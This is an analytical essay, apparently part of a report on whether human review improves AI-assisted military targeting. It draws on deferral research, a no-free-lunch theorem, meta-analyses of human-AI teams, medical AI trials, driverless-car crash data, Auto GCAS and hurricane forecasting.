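The required ratio rises with the machine's accuracy, so it makes sense to send the reviewer only the cases where the machine is unreliable, which is called deferral. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) traces one form of deferral to a 1957 proposal that lets a model abstain and pass the decision to a person. Newer systems estimate both their own chance of being right and the person's, and hand over a case when the person's is higher.

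Suppose the software labels 900 trucks with high confidence and gets 99 percent right, and labels another 100 with low confidence and gets 70 percent right. Alone, it labels 961 correctly. If a reviewer decides only the low-confidence cases and gets 85 right, the total rises to 976. If she also decided the other 900 afresh and got 90 percent of them right, the total would fall to 895. Referring only the low-confidence cases works here because, to improve on the software, she has to be only about 2.3 times as likely to correct a wrong label as to spoil a right one in those cases, compared with 99 times in the rest.

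Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested deferral, in which the AI hands some cases to people, in an online fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o. When the AI gave a statement even odds of being true, people who saw its assessment were right 62 percent of the time. When the AI was confident, people were less accurate than it was. The best policy handed people the statements to which the AI gave a 0.33 to 0.69 probability of being true. Its predicted accuracy was 75.1 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for the AI alone and 73.5 percent for people who saw the AI's assessment on every case. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, people would still be more accurate than the AI on 13.9 percent of cases, but by so little that handing those cases over would gain almost nothing.

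In targeting, deferral would mean that the machine attacks by itself whenever it is confident, which is full autonomy for most targets. An autonomous weapon could also hold its fire when it is unsure. Compared with such a weapon, adding a reviewer would enable attacks on launchers that the weapon would have let go, but wouldn't prevent any wrongful engagements.

The main weakness of deferral is that no one checks the cases where the machine is confident but wrong. There are nine in the example, and there could be many more if the army moves to a region with a type of crane truck that was missing from the training data. The software might label fifty of these trucks as launchers, each with a score of 0.98, so none would be sent to the reviewer.

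The software that decides which cases to hand over has a related problem. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that it makes the best choices only if it can identify the cases on which the person is more likely to be right. It generally can't do this when the person relies on information the system cannot observe. The liaison officer's call makes the analyst the better judge of one particular truck, but nothing in the video would lead the software to refer that truck to her. Deferral therefore works poorly when the reviewer has information the machine lacks, which is the best reason for having a reviewer. Showing her every proposed attack avoids the problem but gives her more chances to overturn correct decisions.

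### The no-free-lunch theorem

Another idea is to have the machine and the reviewer each state a probability that the truck is a launcher, and to combine the two by a fixed rule. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no such rule comes with a guarantee unless it hardly combines anything. Their assumptions are:

- Each case has a yes-or-no answer. Accuracy is the share of cases answered correctly, so both kinds of error count the same.
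- Two or more agents each give a probability of "yes", and these probabilities are calibrated. Of all the cases to which an agent gives 0.8, for example, exactly 80 percent are "yes".
- An agent working alone answers "yes" above 0.5 and "no" below it.
- The team's rule sees only the probabilities, and the same probabilities always produce the same answer.

A rule is *reliable* if, for every possible set of cases and calibrated agents, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent. It is *non-collaborative* if it always gives the answer of one particular agent whenever every probability is strictly between 0 and 1. (When that agent's probability is exactly 0.5, the rule must always give the same answer.) The theorem is that every reliable rule is non-collaborative. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident agent can therefore each be less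 accurate than the least accurate agent.

Take the rule "attack only if both think it is a launcher". The proof contains a recipe for cases that defeat a given rule, and for this one it yields 92 trucks:

| Trucks | What they are | Machine's probability | Reviewer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Launchers | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | Crane truck | 0.9 | 0 |
| 36 | Crane trucks | 0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | Launchers | 0.2 | 0.9 |
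| 1 | Crane truck | 0 | 0.9 |
| 36 | Crane trucks | 0.2 | 0 |

The machine and the reviewer are both calibrated. For instance, the machine gives ten trucks a 0.9 probability of being launchers, and nine of them are. Alone, it attacks all ten, including the one that isn't a launcher, and misses the nine launchers it rates at 0.2, for a total of 10 errors. The reviewer alone also makes 10. But the two never both rate the same truck above 0.5, so the rule that both must do so before an attack results in no attacks and 18 missed launchers.

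The rule "attack if either thinks it is a launcher" would make only 2 errors here but 18 on a mirror-image set of trucks. The army can't tell from the probabilities alone which set it is facing.

In this example, the failed rule produces no wrongful engagements, while the machine alone produces one. Requiring the human and the machine to agree works like a veto, which can't add wrongful engagements. The theorem counts a missed launcher as equal to a wrongful engagement, so for someone who cares mainly about civilians near the target, it weakens the case for a human veto less than it first appears to.

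The one exception is when a calibrated agent gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because the agent is then always right and the team can safely follow it. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one party decide and having the other override only obvious mistakes. A probability of 0.95 isn't enough, because it is an average across cases, and the agent may be wrong in most of those where the other agent disagrees. Human certainty is rarely as reliable as a calibrated 0 or 1. In the fact-checking experiment, 16 percent of the statements that people called definitely true were false.

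The theorem concerns guarantees, not how often teams fail. A particular machine and reviewer may work very well together. Their rule can come with a guarantee if their errors are independent, or if someone has data on how the two behave jointly. An army can't assume independence when both work from the same video, so it would need records of the probability the machine gave for each truck, the probability the reviewer gave, and what the truck really was. True identities are hard to get in war, but exercises with known vehicles could supply them, at least for the kinds of trucks and terrain they include.

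## Do people with AI outperform AI alone in controlled studies?

For years, researchers outside the military have compared how well people alone, AI alone, and people with AI advice do tasks with known answers, such as spotting fake reviews or diagnosing a disease. People usually do better with the advice than without it, but not as well as the AI alone.

### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review began with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported all three results. Many experiments tested several versions of the AI or the task, so the review had 370 comparisons.

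They first compared people who had AI with people who didn't, and called an improvement augmentation. They then compared people who had AI with people alone or AI alone, whichever had the better average, and called an improvement synergy.

They used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much scores typically vary), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points below the baseline.

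| People with AI compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
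| The better of the two, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as approving or refusing an attack. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or a picture. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation, so the gain on creation tasks may be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

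The last two rows matter most for targeting. If machines come to perceive better than soldiers, as the humanitarian argument assumes, then AI-assisted targeting falls in the bottom row, where adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation.

The same reversal occurred within a single experiment. Participants saw an item and the AI's prediction, then gave their own answer. On fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. On pictures of birds, with the same interface and participant pool, the AI alone was also right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with the AI 90 percent. People with the AI must therefore have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every 100 pictures. On the reviews, they replaced more correct AI answers with wrong ones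 than they corrected.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, that would count against human-machine teaming where machine perception is strongest.

But the average predicts little about any particular team, because about 98 percent of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments, not sampling error. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so dividing the task this way could seriously reduce performance or greatly improve it.

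Many of the experiments also measured only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may be worth including people even when the AI is more accurate on average, if they catch rare but very serious errors.

### Practice and feedback

Most participants in these experiments had little chance to become familiar with the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), first posted in December 2025, reanalyzed the same 74 papers. In the typical study, people completed about 30 trials in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

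Human-AI teams did better when people received feedback. Compared with the better of human and AI alone, the teams' average g was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure is reliably different from zero, and Berger and colleagues put the probability that feedback goes with higher synergy at 84 percent. The gap was larger when the AI explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This makes sense because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people who never find out it was wrong can't learn to be more skeptical of later answers.

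The evidence for this is thin. The +0.30 figure rests on 24 comparisons, and no study varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues could track learning from trial to trial in three studies, and participants came to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. The original average probably understates how well trained staff perform with AI when they find out how their decisions turned out, but nobody knows by how much.

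### Why better advice did not help radiologists

Two of the economists who ran the fact-checking experiment also studied professionals, in work that began to appear just after the meta-analysis stopped collecting papers. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists worked under four conditions, seeing the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. For each possible finding, they estimated its probability and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

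Many findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to judge every case and used their average opinion as the standard. If all five made the same error as a participant, that participant's answer would count as correct.

Judged against the specialists' opinion, the AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates toward the AI's, closing about 18 percent of the average gap, but on average they got no closer to the specialists' opinion. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

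To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log of final odds = *b* × log of the strength of the AI's evidence + *d* × log of the odds from the radiologist's own reading

Someone who weighs both sources correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 50 percent chance of being present, and the AI's prediction is independent evidence that is ten times as probable if the finding is present as if it is absent. The odds should rise to 10 to 1, a probability of 91 percent. With *b* at 0.26, they rise only to 1.8 to 1, or about 65 percent.

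Radiologists whose only mistake is underweighting the AI's advice still adjust their assessments in the right direction, but by too little. Underweighting therefore loses some of the benefit of good advice, but it doesn't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse. That happened because they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading of the same image, and so double-counted the evidence the two shared.

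For example, say that 10 percent of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the chance at 70 percent, while the AI, working from the same shadow, puts it at 40 percent. If the radiologist forgets that they share the evidence, 40 percent looks like further support, because it is well above 10. Under the fitted model, the estimate goes up to 77 percent. But if the AI is the better reader of shadows, its lower figure is a reason to come down. (The patient is invented, but the weights are the estimated ones.)

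The researchers estimate that neglecting the shared evidence would push a radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of cases. With the AI's predictions, radiologists' estimates in these cases were about 4 percentage points further from the standard. They were 9.5 points closer in another 25 percent of cases, and 3 points further away in the rest, where radiologists would move the right way but might overshoot. Across all cases, the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

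Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. When a missed finding is serious enough, their best policy involves a radiologist in about half the cases, and in most of those the radiologist works without the AI. This challenges both full autonomy and the usual form of human-machine teaming, in which the operator sees the machine's label before deciding. But if radiologists did not make the two mistakes in combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

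Rules for military AI focus mostly on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, but these radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people underweight AI advice.

Daily use may change that. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12 percent. Some still rejected half, and others accepted nearly all. Patient mortality did not change. Rejections would fall whether doctors learned that the software was usually right or stopped checking it, and agreement rates alone can't distinguish the two.

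### Doctors with language models

Newer studies give doctors written cases and help from a large language model. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with ordinary reference sources, and half of them also had GPT-4.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same format with 70 US physicians but structured the collaboration more. The physician and a customized GPT-4 each assessed the case, and the AI could then write a synthesis pointing out where they agreed and disagreed.

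In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first on their own and then again after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical sources and cites them.

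| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The first two rows are scores for reasoning about a case. The third is the share of cases with the right diagnosis among the top three, and the fourth is the share of correct answers. (The 87.5 percent for CORA alone follows from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report.)

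The AI alone did best in all four. In the trial by Everett and colleagues its lead over doctors with AI was not statistically significant, but they scored only 30 AI answers, too few to rule out a gap of several points. (Their abstract puts the AI at 90 percent, their results section at 87.)

Human review did not meet the break-even condition in the dermatology study. Over 736 decisions, CORA was right 644 times and wrong 92 times. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. They were about three times as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a right one. Because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong, they would have had to be more than seven times as likely to improve on it.

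The physicians' trust in CORA depended heavily on the citations. When physicians began with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, those who saw no supporting citation kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported CORA kept theirs in 8 of 23. An analyst may be in a similar position when the label "launcher" appears next to an intercepted message that seems to confirm it.

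The kidney specialists and their colleagues mostly made the opposite mistake of not accepting correct suggestions. When their first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, they ended up with the right answer in only 85 of 178 cases. Just one of their 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

How people and AI work together also seems to matter. Access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' scores in the 2024 trial, while the more structured method in Everett and colleagues' study raised physicians' scores by 7 to 10 points. In that method, the AI was supposed to assess each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced its assessment.

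The AI probably does better on written cases than it would in practice, because someone has already gathered the relevant facts about a patient and put them into a form that a language model can use. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat humans in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as tasks became more realistic and clinicians more experienced. On the other hand, all the models in the table are well behind the best ones now available.

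### Cancer screening with separate roles

In breast-cancer screening, researchers have tested a different arrangement, in which AI is used to set how much human attention each case gets. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 women received AI-supported screening and 52,872 received standard screening.

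AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a negative result.

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This showed that the AI-supported method was not meaningfully worse, but Gommers told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the study lacked the statistical power to show that it was better.

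Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a trial led from Córdoba, Spain, in which no radiologist read the mammograms that the AI classified as low risk, about two thirds of the total. Cancer.fr reports that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 percent and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But the recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, was 14.8 percent higher, and the researchers could not show that it was acceptably close to the standard rate.

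These are the most encouraging results for human-machine teaming in medicine, and they come from real patients. But both trials compared the new arrangement with human readers, and neither had a group in which the AI alone decided every woman's case. The trials therefore show that people with AI outperformed people alone (augmentation), but they didn't test whether people with AI outperform AI alone (synergy).

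AI alone might also do much worse in some places than in others. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that AI alone had an average accuracy of 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But its accuracy in a new screening program would likely fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

### From patients to targets

Some of these findings probably apply to targeting. Analysts who watch the same video as the software are also likely to double-count the evidence they share with it, which can make them surer that a doubtful truck is a target and less likely to veto the attack. The benefit of clinical history also supports giving reviewers information that the software lacks.

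The screening results are harder to apply to targeting. Doctors can accept more recalls to detect more cancers, because further tests will clear most healthy women before anyone treats them. In targeting, a false alarm that passes human review may lead to a wrongful attack. An army could copy the division of labor, but it would need a similar follow-up test, such as a second sensor or a closer look, before it could tolerate false alarms in the same way.

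Medicine also has no adversary, whereas an enemy can study what targeting software gets wrong and disguise vehicles accordingly. The software may therefore be much less accurate in battle than in tests, which could make human review more valuable. Reviewers with the same record as the dermatology physicians would reduce the accuracy of an AI that is right 87.5 percent of the time, but would improve it once deception had pushed the AI's accuracy below about 76 percent. This assumes the deception fools only the software, but an inflatable launcher that looks real on video might fool the reviewers too.

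The participants in these studies also had more time than a Maven operator working at top speed, who has 45 seconds. The radiologists reading chest X-rays had no time limit and spent nearly three minutes on each patient, and the AI's predictions slowed them slightly. Everett and colleagues' physicians took about 11 minutes per case. Under greater time pressure, people might catch fewer errors than the doctors did or simply accept the machine's recommendations, but only experiments on military tasks can show whether they would.

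The experiment with hotel reviews and birds also can't show how well people catch rare errors, because its AI was wrong about once in every four items. Software that an army would seriously consider for full autonomy should be wrong far less often.

Breast cancer screening comes closer, and it suggests how large a test would have to be. The MASAI trial, with more than 105,000 women, recorded about 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other, too small a difference to establish that AI support reduced them. To show that human review cuts wrongful engagements from, say, 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 decisions, an army would need more than 105,000 test decisions, each about a vehicle whose identity it already knew.

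In war, a military often won't know whether a targeting decision was correct. A cancer that screening misses is usually diagnosed eventually, so a trial can count it. But a strike may destroy the evidence of what a truck was, and if a reviewer vetoes the strike, the truck drives away and may never be identified. Economists call this the selective labels problem: people's decisions about cases determine which outcomes become known. Agarwal and colleagues avoided it by having specialists judge every patient. A panel of senior analysts could judge every truck in the same way, but this wouldn't work where the video itself is misleading.

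This also limits what reviewers can learn on the job. If people learn when to trust an AI through feedback, an analyst who vetoes attacks for a year without finding out what any of the trucks were may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

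## What do driving, aviation and weather forecasting show about assistance and autonomy?

In most of those experiments, people used an unfamiliar AI for a single session. Cars, fighter aircraft and hurricane forecasts provide a longer record of systems that are in daily use and whose failures are usually easy to notice.

### Driverless taxis

Engineers sort driving automation into levels. A Level 2 car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, much like a human on the loop. A Level 4 car drives itself without supervision under certain conditions, such as within a particular city.

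The best data on Level 4 come from Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The reduction depends on the type of crash:

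| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

These counts ignore fault, so the last row includes any crash in which a human driver ran into the back of a taxi.

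The human baseline comes from police records of passenger car crashes on the same kinds of roads, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it toward the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury figures, because the federal government estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. That correction could be too large for these cities, but even without it, the taxis had roughly three quarters fewer injury crashes than the human baseline.

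The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside group funded by American insurers, found a similar result. It reviewed the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The advantage was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 4 percent worse.

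Even this check relies on Waymo for the mileage. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo's competitors keep their mileage private, so nobody outside can calculate their crash rates. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can cover every company but doesn't measure how often their cars crash.

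Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also see limits in data from cars that drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. A driverless taxi can also stop when it meets a situation it can't handle, and crash statistics leave out the resulting disruption. Senator Markey's office (2026) complains in a letter that federal data omit sudden unplanned stops and frozen vehicles that block emergency crews. The equivalent in targeting would be to count wrongful engagements but not missed launchers.

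### Drivers with assistance

The humanitarian argument compares autonomous weapons with unaided soldiers, and most of the Waymo figures make the same kind of comparison. One study, summarized in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), comes closer to testing assisted humans. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, and 88 and 92 percent fewer than all drivers. This implies that drivers of the newest cars had perhaps 15 to 20 percent fewer claims than average, so assistance closed only a small part of the gap between the average driver and Waymo.

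But those drivers did not have Waymo's sensors or software, so the study can't isolate the effect of removing the driver.

The type of assistance matters a lot. IIHS (2024) found that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which act only when a crash is close, had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without them. Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed continuously, had no such clear benefit. Rogues that also had Level 2 automation had 62 percent fewer crashes, but its apparent benefit was the same on slow roads, where drivers seldom have much use for it. The cars with Level 2 automation were also more likely to have good headlights, and the difference in crashes was greatest in the dark.

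The Rogues were 2017 to 2019 models, and the records don't show whether the automation was on when they crashed. Newer systems may be better, but much of the evidence about them comes from individual crashes, which can show how supervision fails but not how often.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two such crashes. In San Antonio one night in 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode was doing almost 75 miles per hour when it hit a Honda that had stopped in its lane, killing the Honda's driver. The car ahead of the Ford had changed lanes just in time. The Ford's driver was distracted by the infotainment screen, and neither driver nor car braked. A camera was monitoring the driver's eyes, but each brief glance at the road reset the timer for its alert.

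The board said the Ford's collision-avoidance software probably could not handle approaching a stationary car at highway speed in the dark. The design left such situations to the driver, who had come to depend on the software.

Sometimes the driver gets no useful warning. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes nine crashes involving Tesla's supervised system, which relies on cameras alone. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact.

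Tesla has advertised much lower crash rates for its supervised system than for human drivers. The letter from Senator Markey's office points out that the company compared its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. Tesla also compared its relatively new cars with the whole US fleet.

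### Why removing the driver can work

A company can sell a supervised driving system with known gaps and rely on the driver to handle them. A driverless taxi has no driver, so the company has to fix the software or keep its cars away from places where it fails. The taxi also never has to hand control to a driver. In a supervised car, a distracted driver must look up, work out what is wrong and then brake, while the car covers 110 feet every second at 75 miles per hour.

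So a capable machine on streets that suit it can do better than a weaker machine with an inattentive supervisor. But the humanitarian argument's missing premise is that the same machine would do better without the person. The IIHS data include 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars and 25 of supervised ones, but IIHS gives mileage only for the driverless cars, so their crash rates can't be compared. Even with the mileage, the comparison could mislead if Waymo used safety drivers mainly where its software was least proven.

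### A machine that takes over from the pilot

Automatic emergency braking leaves the driving to a person and intervenes at the last moment. Fighter aircraft have a more drastic version, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to stop pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. They can happen when a hard turn makes a pilot black out or lose all sense of which way is up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* also lists target fixation as a cause, in which a pilot concentrates so hard on a target that they stop noticing the ground.

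The system works like this:

1. The software continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain.
2. It does nothing as long as there is still room for an emergency recovery.
3. When that room is about to run out, it takes the controls, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.
4. It then hands control back to the pilot.

The pilot does not have to approve the system's actions but can override them, according to Defence Blog. Air Combat Command, which runs most of the US Air Force's fighters, says the system should activate only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground.

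That narrow condition makes the system a good reviewer. Here the machine reviews the human, so the break-even condition applies with the roles reversed. Pilots are almost always right about where the ground is, so a system that intervened even slightly too readily would interrupt safe flying far more often than it prevented a crash. Waiting until the last moment avoids this. A pilot in control would already have pulled up by then, so the lack of any reaction is strong evidence that something has happened to the pilot.

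The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The system saved two pilots within four months of entering service, according to Air Force Magazine. In the first save, the software pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a split second before it would have hit the ground. In 2016 it rescued a trainee who had passed out, as Thuloweit describes in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

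The laboratory also says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. A count of saves can't confirm that, because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and any needless pull-ups. But it is fairly clear what would have happened in each save if the system had not intervened, which is harder to judge for most vetoed attacks.

The case for this kind of autonomy depends on the task being simple. Hills are fixed and mapped, and a needless pull-up usually does no more than interrupt a maneuver. The nearest equivalent in targeting would be a machine that can only block an attack, but it would have to recognize a crane truck or a bus, which is much harder than locating a hill.

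### Hurricane forecasters and a better model

Of the three fields, hurricane forecasting comes closest to comparing an AI-assisted human with the same AI alone. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts a storm's track (where its center will go) and intensity (its strongest winds) up to five days ahead. Forecasters first look at many models, which since 2025 have included one from Google DeepMind. Afterward, the center scores both its own forecasts and the models' against what the storm did.

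Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that through September 6, 2026, DeepMind's AI model beat the official forecasts of hurricane tracks by as much as 30 percent five days ahead. The two were about equally accurate on intensity. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a formula that combines several models and corrects their usual biases.

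The gap between the AI and the forecasters was smaller in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the AI predicted Atlantic storm tracks slightly better than the forecasters up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it did better from two to five days ahead. Part of the wider gap in 2026 may therefore reflect where the storms were. The Pacific had a record number of hurricanes that year, while the first Atlantic hurricane did not form until October.

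Unlike the participants in most laboratory studies, these forecasters are experts and learn the outcome of every forecast. Their track forecasts were still less accurate than those of a model whose output they could consult. Either they gave the model too little weight, as the radiologists did with their AI, or they were aiming for something besides accuracy.

Lowry's account supports the second explanation, at least in part. Model forecasts can swing back and forth every 6 or 12 hours, and a county can't start and cancel an evacuation each time, so the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its track jumped around while the official one shifted gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the scores, thought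 the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

Forecasters also have to decide which model to trust. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026, conventional models first projected that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's projected the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, so specialists choose among them and blend them. Specialists also study live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, which he says an algorithm does not do.

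That extra information seems to help most with intensity. Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025 as one of the strongest Atlantic storms on record. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that the official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than every model up to four days ahead, while DeepMind's model predicted the storm's path as well as the official forecasts or slightly better. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) says its model helped by predicting Melissa's rapid strengthening. If so, people with the AI beat the AI alone on intensity, though this was only one storm.

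The physics may explain the pattern. Large-scale air currents steer a hurricane, and a global model represents those well. The hurricane's strength depends much more on small-scale processes around its core, where reconnaissance planes take measurements. Information from a separate source is useful if it bears on what the machine gets wrong.

### How far targeting resembles these cases

| | Limits of the task | Time for a human to act | How people learn the result |
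|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Streets the company has chosen | No driver aboard | Crash reports and miles driven |
| Supervised car | Roads where the driver may switch it on | Often a few seconds | Crash reports, usually without miles |
| Ground collision avoidance | One maneuver over mapped terrain | Almost none left | The aircraft recovers or crashes |
| Hurricane forecast | Position and wind speed up to five days ahead | Hours | Scores for every forecast |
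| Strike on a suspected launcher | An area and time period, with an enemy in it | Seconds to hours | Often never |

Waymo can keep its cars off streets that its software handles badly. An army can confine an autonomous weapon to one valley for two hours, but the enemy decides what to drive through the valley and how to disguise it. Limits on area and time work best where little besides the target could be present, as on some stretches of open sea.

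Time alone does not favor human control. The Ford driver in San Antonio was at the wheel for the whole trip and still failed to notice the car ahead, whereas hurricane forecasters have a fixed period in which they must produce a forecast. An analyst with ten minutes and a second source of information is in a position similar to the forecasters'. An analyst who watches a weapon choose its own targets, with a button to stop it, is closer to the driver.

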